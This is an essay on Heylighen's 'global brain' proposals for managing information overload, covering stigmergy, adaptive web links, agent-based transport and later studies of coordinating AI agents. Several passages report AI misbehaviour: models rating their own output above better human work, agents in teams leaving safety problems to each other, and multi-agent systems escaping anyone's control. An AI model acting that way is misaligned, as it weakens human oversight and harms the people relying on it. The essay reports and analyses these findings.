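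Programming with AI can illustrate the bottleneck. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that writing code takes 40 percent of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes only this part four times faster. A software firm can then release only about 43 percent more software, because testing, planning and waiting for approval take as long as before. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the increase would be only 67 percent. If downloads don't rise as much as releases, users may have no attention left for more software, or they may not want it.

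Similarly, if AI helps scientists propose hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses could pile up in laboratories. This would support Heylighen's point about bottlenecks more than his point about attention, because a hypothesis may have to wait for a free microscope or for cells to grow, as well as for someone to have time to think about it.

The opposite result would count against Heylighen. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reverts stays the same. The number of reversions would still double, and the firm can revert only the faults it notices. Even so, the firm would have doubled one kind of output without a visible loss of quality, which should be difficult if its developers' attention were the limit.

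### When machines can judge

In 2002 Heylighen thought that letting machines do more of the reading and deciding would relieve the shortage of human attention only in narrow fields. He expected AI's successes "for the foreseeable future" to be specialized programs, such as expert systems and chess players, while real decisions would still require human experience. Experts cannot spell out everything they know in a form that programmers can use, so a machine would have to learn for itself by acting in the world. Heylighen saw little sense in building an expensive robot that could at best imitate a child's slow development. He concluded that filtering also needs a person as the final judge of whether a document is relevant, because a keyword search cannot tell "kind" meaning "type" from "kind" meaning "friendly".

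This forecast was wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject and can usually use context to identify which sense of "kind" a writer means.

In Hunger for Wholeness' interview *Why AI Optimism and Our Values can Synergize with Francis Heylighen*, recorded after ChatGPT appeared, Heylighen says that he now uses such systems a lot. They give him quick, coherent answers to complex questions for which he would otherwise have to gather thousands of separate pieces of information. He attributes their ability to the millions of human texts they were trained on. He was therefore partly right in 2002 that intelligence needs human experience, but machines could acquire it second-hand from writing, without a body. He also says that AI can only repeat what people have put into it, and that people should concentrate on adding something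 new. The first claim is already out of date, since AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved before.

If a machine can read and judge as well as a person, how much one person can read no longer limits what society can take into account. Someone still has to find the machine's mistakes, and who can do so depends on the task. Suppose a diagnostic system is wrong in 20 of every 100 very hard cases. Physicians who would solve only 40 of the 100 themselves would have trouble identifying the 20 errors. A patient's response to treatment may reveal an error without the physician having to repeat the whole diagnosis, but for some patients this feedback will come too late.

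In research, human attention can still be the limit, because an expert may judge results better than a model does. A model can write a fluent report that misses the key finding, or rate its own output above better human work. A second model would not be a safe checker if it has the same bias. An expert therefore still has to read the results, and each additional report takes more of the expert's time.

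Heylighen returned to the subject in March 2026 with three essays in his online newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. He holds that large language models are not sentient, relates this to existential risk, and describes chatbots as not goal-directed. In the third essay, *Cultivating the Noosphere* (the noosphere is the sphere of all human knowledge), he says people's role is to grow information instead of consuming it. If AI has no goals of its own, people must still decide what matters. That takes much less attention than reading everything, but people who leave the reading to a machine can weigh only what it passes on, and they cannot easily know what it left out.

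## Whether a distributed system could restore control

In the second of the 2002 papers, Heylighen proposed a network in which people and programs each handle what they do best and share the results with everyone else. He did not want people simply to hand their decisions to a machine.

### Why simpler remedies fall short

Heylighen first considered making people more capable. By his figures, Americans spent about 4 years in school in 1870 and about 18 in 1990, but schooling cannot keep growing once people study all their lives. Managers and scientists, who have studied the most, also seem to suffer the most from overload. Intelligence rises too slowly. Programs raised children's test scores by several points, but the effect disappeared within about a year after they ended.

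Heylighen estimates that better-educated people, rules for the use of attention and computer programs would at most triple society's capacity if their effects only added up. If the number of options keeps doubling, it would exceed that tripled capacity after about 1.6 doublings. He therefore wants the three to multiply each other's effects. But even a thousandfold gain would last only about ten doublings, so the network also has to keep improving.

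He also thought that no person or machine could control such a network from the centre. He gave little argument for this, but Bar-Yam argues in *Human Civilization II* that a group controlled by one person cannot behave in a more complex way than that person. In a hierarchy, managers simplify reports on the way up and add detail to orders on the way down. This works for soldiers marching in a row or workers pasting eyes on dolls, but it fails when the omitted details matter. If the person at the top makes ten yes-or-no decisions a day, the organization can choose among only 1,024 overall courses of action that day, however many people work in it. A hierarchy is also slow, because news that requires everyone to respond must first reach the top.

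Bar-Yam cites the end of the Soviet Union and the thinning of corporate bureaucracies as signs of this limit, though he grants that they do not prove it. The limit depends on the controller's capacity, so a powerful enough computer at the top could raise it. Even if hierarchies fail, a network still needs another way to coordinate people.

### The collective mental map

Heylighen's solution is a "collective mental map", a network of documents, programs and human experts joined by links that change with use. He took the idea from ants. An ant that finds food strengthens its chemical trail on the way home. Other ants prefer strong trails and add to them, so the most efficient routes end up with the strongest trails without any ant comparing the routes.

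Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the concept to explain how termites build complex nests without a blueprint. In his February 2026 essay *Stigmergy*, Heylighen gives Wikipedia as a human example. A reader notices a mistake and corrects it, and the new version prompts someone else to add what is still missing, without anyone having to assign the work.

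Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, explains how links between web pages could develop in the same way:

1. Someone opens two pages within a short time.
2. The software strengthens the link between them, or creates one if there was none.
3. Each page displays only links above a minimum strength, so links that few people use may disappear.
4. Later readers see the links that earlier readers found useful, and their own choices change the links again.

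The procedure copies Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when they are active in close succession.

Heylighen and his colleague Bollen built a small experimental web of concepts on this principle. When a user selected "building", "work" and "paper", the program retrieved "office". It used "spreading activation", which adds up the strengths of the links from all the selected words. For example, "office" might have links of strength 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 to the three words, while "house" has a link of 0.9 to "building", 0.2 to "work" and none to "paper". "Office" would then score 1.5 and "house" 1.1, so the program would choose "office" even though "house" has the stronger link to "building". Users can therefore find something they can't name. But one good answer from a small system is weak evidence of how the method would perform on the whole web.

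Following trails can also favor one page over an equally good one through early luck. If two such pages start with one visit each, and every new reader chooses between them in proportion to their past visits, there is an even chance that one of them will get more than three quarters of the visits in the long run. Hiding weak links makes this worse, because readers cannot click on a link they don't see. Someone may still revive a hidden link by reaching the two pages it connects another way.

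### The transport proposal

Heylighen's most detailed example is city transport. Since spring 2001 the Brussels public transport company had offered a website that worked out the quickest combination of walking, tram, bus and subway between two addresses. Heylighen wanted each traveller to also have a software agent, a program that would follow the journey in real time, pay the fares and negotiate routes and prices with the transport system on the traveller's behalf. Vans would drive to wherever people were waiting, like the group taxis of many poorer countries. Passengers on busy routes would share the cost, while someone travelling alone late at night might wait longer and pay more. Private drivers could sell their empty seats in the same way.

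The cheapest journey for one traveller may cause noise and pollution for others. Heylighen therefore wanted the government to add taxes and subsidies that change in real time. To use invented prices, suppose a bus trip costs €4 and a train trip €5. When sensors register bad air, the pollution charge rises to €2 for the bus and 50 cents for the train, which makes the train cheaper, at €5.50 against €6. When the air clears, the charges fall again, through the same kind of feedback a thermostat uses. Fixed rules would protect other collective interests, for example by keeping noisy buses away from a hospital.

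Nobody could calculate the best routes for a whole city. Even a single van making a round trip of 20 addresses has about 60 million billion possible routes. Heylighen argues that good routes are enough, and that programs modelled on ants find them surprisingly well.

Transport suits Heylighen's method because punctuality is easy to measure. He extends the method to factories and medicine, where the system would look for the "shortest" route from illness to health while limiting cost, pain and side effects. Patients, doctors and insurers are much less likely to agree on how to weigh these against one another.

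### Does behaviour reveal what people value?

The links can improve only if people's behaviour indicates what is useful to them. Heylighen suggested inferring this from how long they spend reading a document, so that they would not have to rate anything. But he writes in the same paper that people have little control over the drives that direct their attention, such as sex, status and danger, and that news and publicity agencies exploit this. Reading time may therefore be an unreliable measure of usefulness, since someone may spend ten minutes on an alarming story and regret it afterwards.

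Twitter's ranking of posts is a large-scale example of learning from behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets chosen by its engagement-based algorithm with a feed that showed the newest first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. This is strong evidence against treating engagement as a measure of value in politics, but weaker evidence against doing so when someone is looking for a bus or a repair manual, because that person has less reason to linger over something useless.

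When Milli and colleagues explored ranking content by what users said they wanted, they found less angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly more that reinforced users' existing views.

Heylighen suggested getting more considered judgments by charging readers a small default amount for each page and letting them later move the money from disappointing pages to better ones. Since they could not keep the money, they would gain nothing by calling every page worthless. But they would have to stop and judge what they had read, which takes some of the attention the system is supposed to save.

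### Do personal agents work well together?

In the transport proposal, each agent serves one traveller, and shared information is supposed to benefit everyone, but it can also send everyone the same way. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. With 600 cars on one road and 400 on the other, the trips take 22 and 18 minutes. If every agent receives these times and picks the faster road, all the trips take 30 minutes. The best result, 20 minutes for everyone, requires only one in six drivers on the busier road to switch.

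AI agents that run on the same model are especially likely to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to place a job at one of two locations, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When agents running on one model received a record of an earlier success, all nine chose the larger location in all 24 runs. They completed six jobs in each run and left the smaller location empty. If each agent had picked the smaller location with a probability of 0.22, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

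People can make more varied choices than AI agents, or at least different ones. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents received the same warning. People took the less crowded road, which the agents avoided. In mixed groups with a high share of agents, people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. A traveller who relied on such an agent would have done better to choose the road themselves.

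Agents have similar trouble sharing a calendar or a budget. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) tested five leading models in 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for a software release. They compared one agent serving all the users with separate agents for each user, which either could or could not message each other. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. Without messages, they failed completely in two settings, and even with messages they did substantially worse than the single agent.

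These results are awkward for Heylighen because the centralized arrangement did better. They don't refute Bar-Yam, since one agent can keep track of a clinic's calendar but perhaps not of a whole city. The researchers also varied whether agents could send messages, whereas Heylighen relies mainly on prices that adjust to demand. In a fair test of his proposal, agents would pay more as a road or a calendar filled up.

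A team can also be less safe than its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that the good behaviour a single model had learned in training did not automatically carry over to a team of the same models. One reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document raised the team's behaviour to the single agent's standard. The document fits Heylighen's idea of coordination through a shared environment, but the safety lead adds a small amount of hierarchy. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

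### More connection, more complexity

The network might also add to the complexity it is meant to manage. In *Complexity, Cybernetics, and Informing Science*, Gill describes a positive feedback loop in which people who find the world confusing build systems that gather more information and react faster. These systems connect more people and organizations, who then react faster to one another. Conditions change more abruptly, so people need still better systems.

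Gill's example is the US airline industry after deregulation in 1978. Airlines that owned reservation systems, particularly American and United, used them to change prices quickly and put rivals under severe pressure. A fairly stable industry became very volatile, so the airlines needed even more from their reservation systems. This is one case, and deregulation alone would have caused some of the upheaval.

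Heylighen relies on fast reactions to stop problems before they spread, but Gill counts fast reactions among the causes of turbulence. Both can be right, because a fast reaction can help one participant at the expense of the others, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. Speed therefore helps only if the system's rules make individual reactions serve a common goal, as a toll does when it spreads traffic over two roads.

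Schneider (2024), a philosopher, doubts in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that anyone could enforce such rules. She expects AI services from competing companies to interact and form "megasystems" that behave in ways nobody designed. Each company can correct its own chatbot, but no company or government has authority over all of them. Even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends, because several networks can use the same app. She considers earlier writing on the global brain, including Heylighen's, inclined to utopianism because it did not anticipate misaligned AI, cybersecurity threats or social media bubbles.

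Heylighen accepts that nobody can plan or supervise the global brain. He expects it to assemble itself over decades of trial and error, because evolution favours cooperation, though he adds that only time can tell. But evolution is a weak guarantee, because it also favours computer viruses and junk mail that spread well. Schneider's evidence is limited too. In one of her examples, a simulated game of hide-and-seek, teams of AI agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. But the experiments with teams of Claude models support her narrower claim that a system can be unsafe even if each part is safe on its own.

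### Who sets the weights

Someone must also decide which collective goals the network should serve. Heylighen distinguishes "hard" constraints, which block a document such as a bomb recipe, from "soft" ones, which only make a document harder to find. Soft constraints might apply to tobacco advertisements, racist propaganda and quack cures. To apply them, the system could give "responsible" users, such as parents, experts or a government-approved board, more influence over the links. Heylighen calls the choice of constraints a "thorny political issue" that needs wide discussion.

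Even the soft version can hide pages from readers. If a page displays only links with a strength of at least 0.2, and the board halves a link's strength from 0.3 to 0.15, readers of that page no longer see the link. Heylighen said that a quack cure would be "virtually unreachable" from a page of advice for cancer patients. Many people would approve of that, but the same method could hide a minority's political views. He also worried that search engines were selling places in their results, and thought that stopping this would need some form of legal control. Whoever sets the link strengths has a great deal of power over what people read, even if the network has no central controller.

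One reader of the stigmergy essay asked how the method could work among people whose goals conflict. This is less of a problem for ants, which largely share their colony's interests, and for Wikipedia, where most contributors want an accurate article. But drivers, airlines and political parties often want incompatible things.

### From the global brain to a shared worldview

Agreement on goals would make the weights easier to set, and Heylighen had looked for it before he wrote the two papers. In *Contemporary Problems*, Heylighen (2000) called an integrated worldview the best overall strategy against overload, fragmented knowledge and eroding values. He wrote that it would also help people develop technologies such as "intelligent web systems". In 2002 he made the technology his main remedy, but he still wrote in the essay on utopia that the lack of a shared worldview made people's anxiety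 worse. He also suggested that humanists might see the global brain as an entity with "God-like powers".

By 2007 Heylighen was giving more weight to institutions, which limit the conflicts that closer contact makes possible, and to stigmergy, which lets people collaborate without intending to. In the later essay *Return to Eden?*, he attributed near-divine powers to the global brain.

The April 2025 version of *The Third Story of the Universe* again put the worldview first. Heylighen and colleagues argue that religion gives people meaning but no longer describes the universe accurately, while classical science makes accurate predictions but offers no values. They want to combine the strengths of both by telling the story of a universe that organizes itself into ever more complex wholes. People would find a purpose in helping humanity, its technology and the ecosystem work together.

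They hope that this story will restore people's sense of coherence. The studies they cite found that people with a stronger sense of coherence cope better with stress. In one study it protected against anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, while religiosity had no meaningful link with any of these. But these findings do not show that a new worldview would strengthen anyone's sense of coherence. People can also feel that the world is manageable when it is not, as investors can the day before a crash.

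A worldview could help with control in a more practical way if it led people to agree on common goals. But Heylighen and colleagues warn that stories which bind a group together can also weaken its members' critical thinking. The goals of their own story, fitness and synergy, are so general that people who accept them can still disagree about whether to charge a polluting bus one euro or two.
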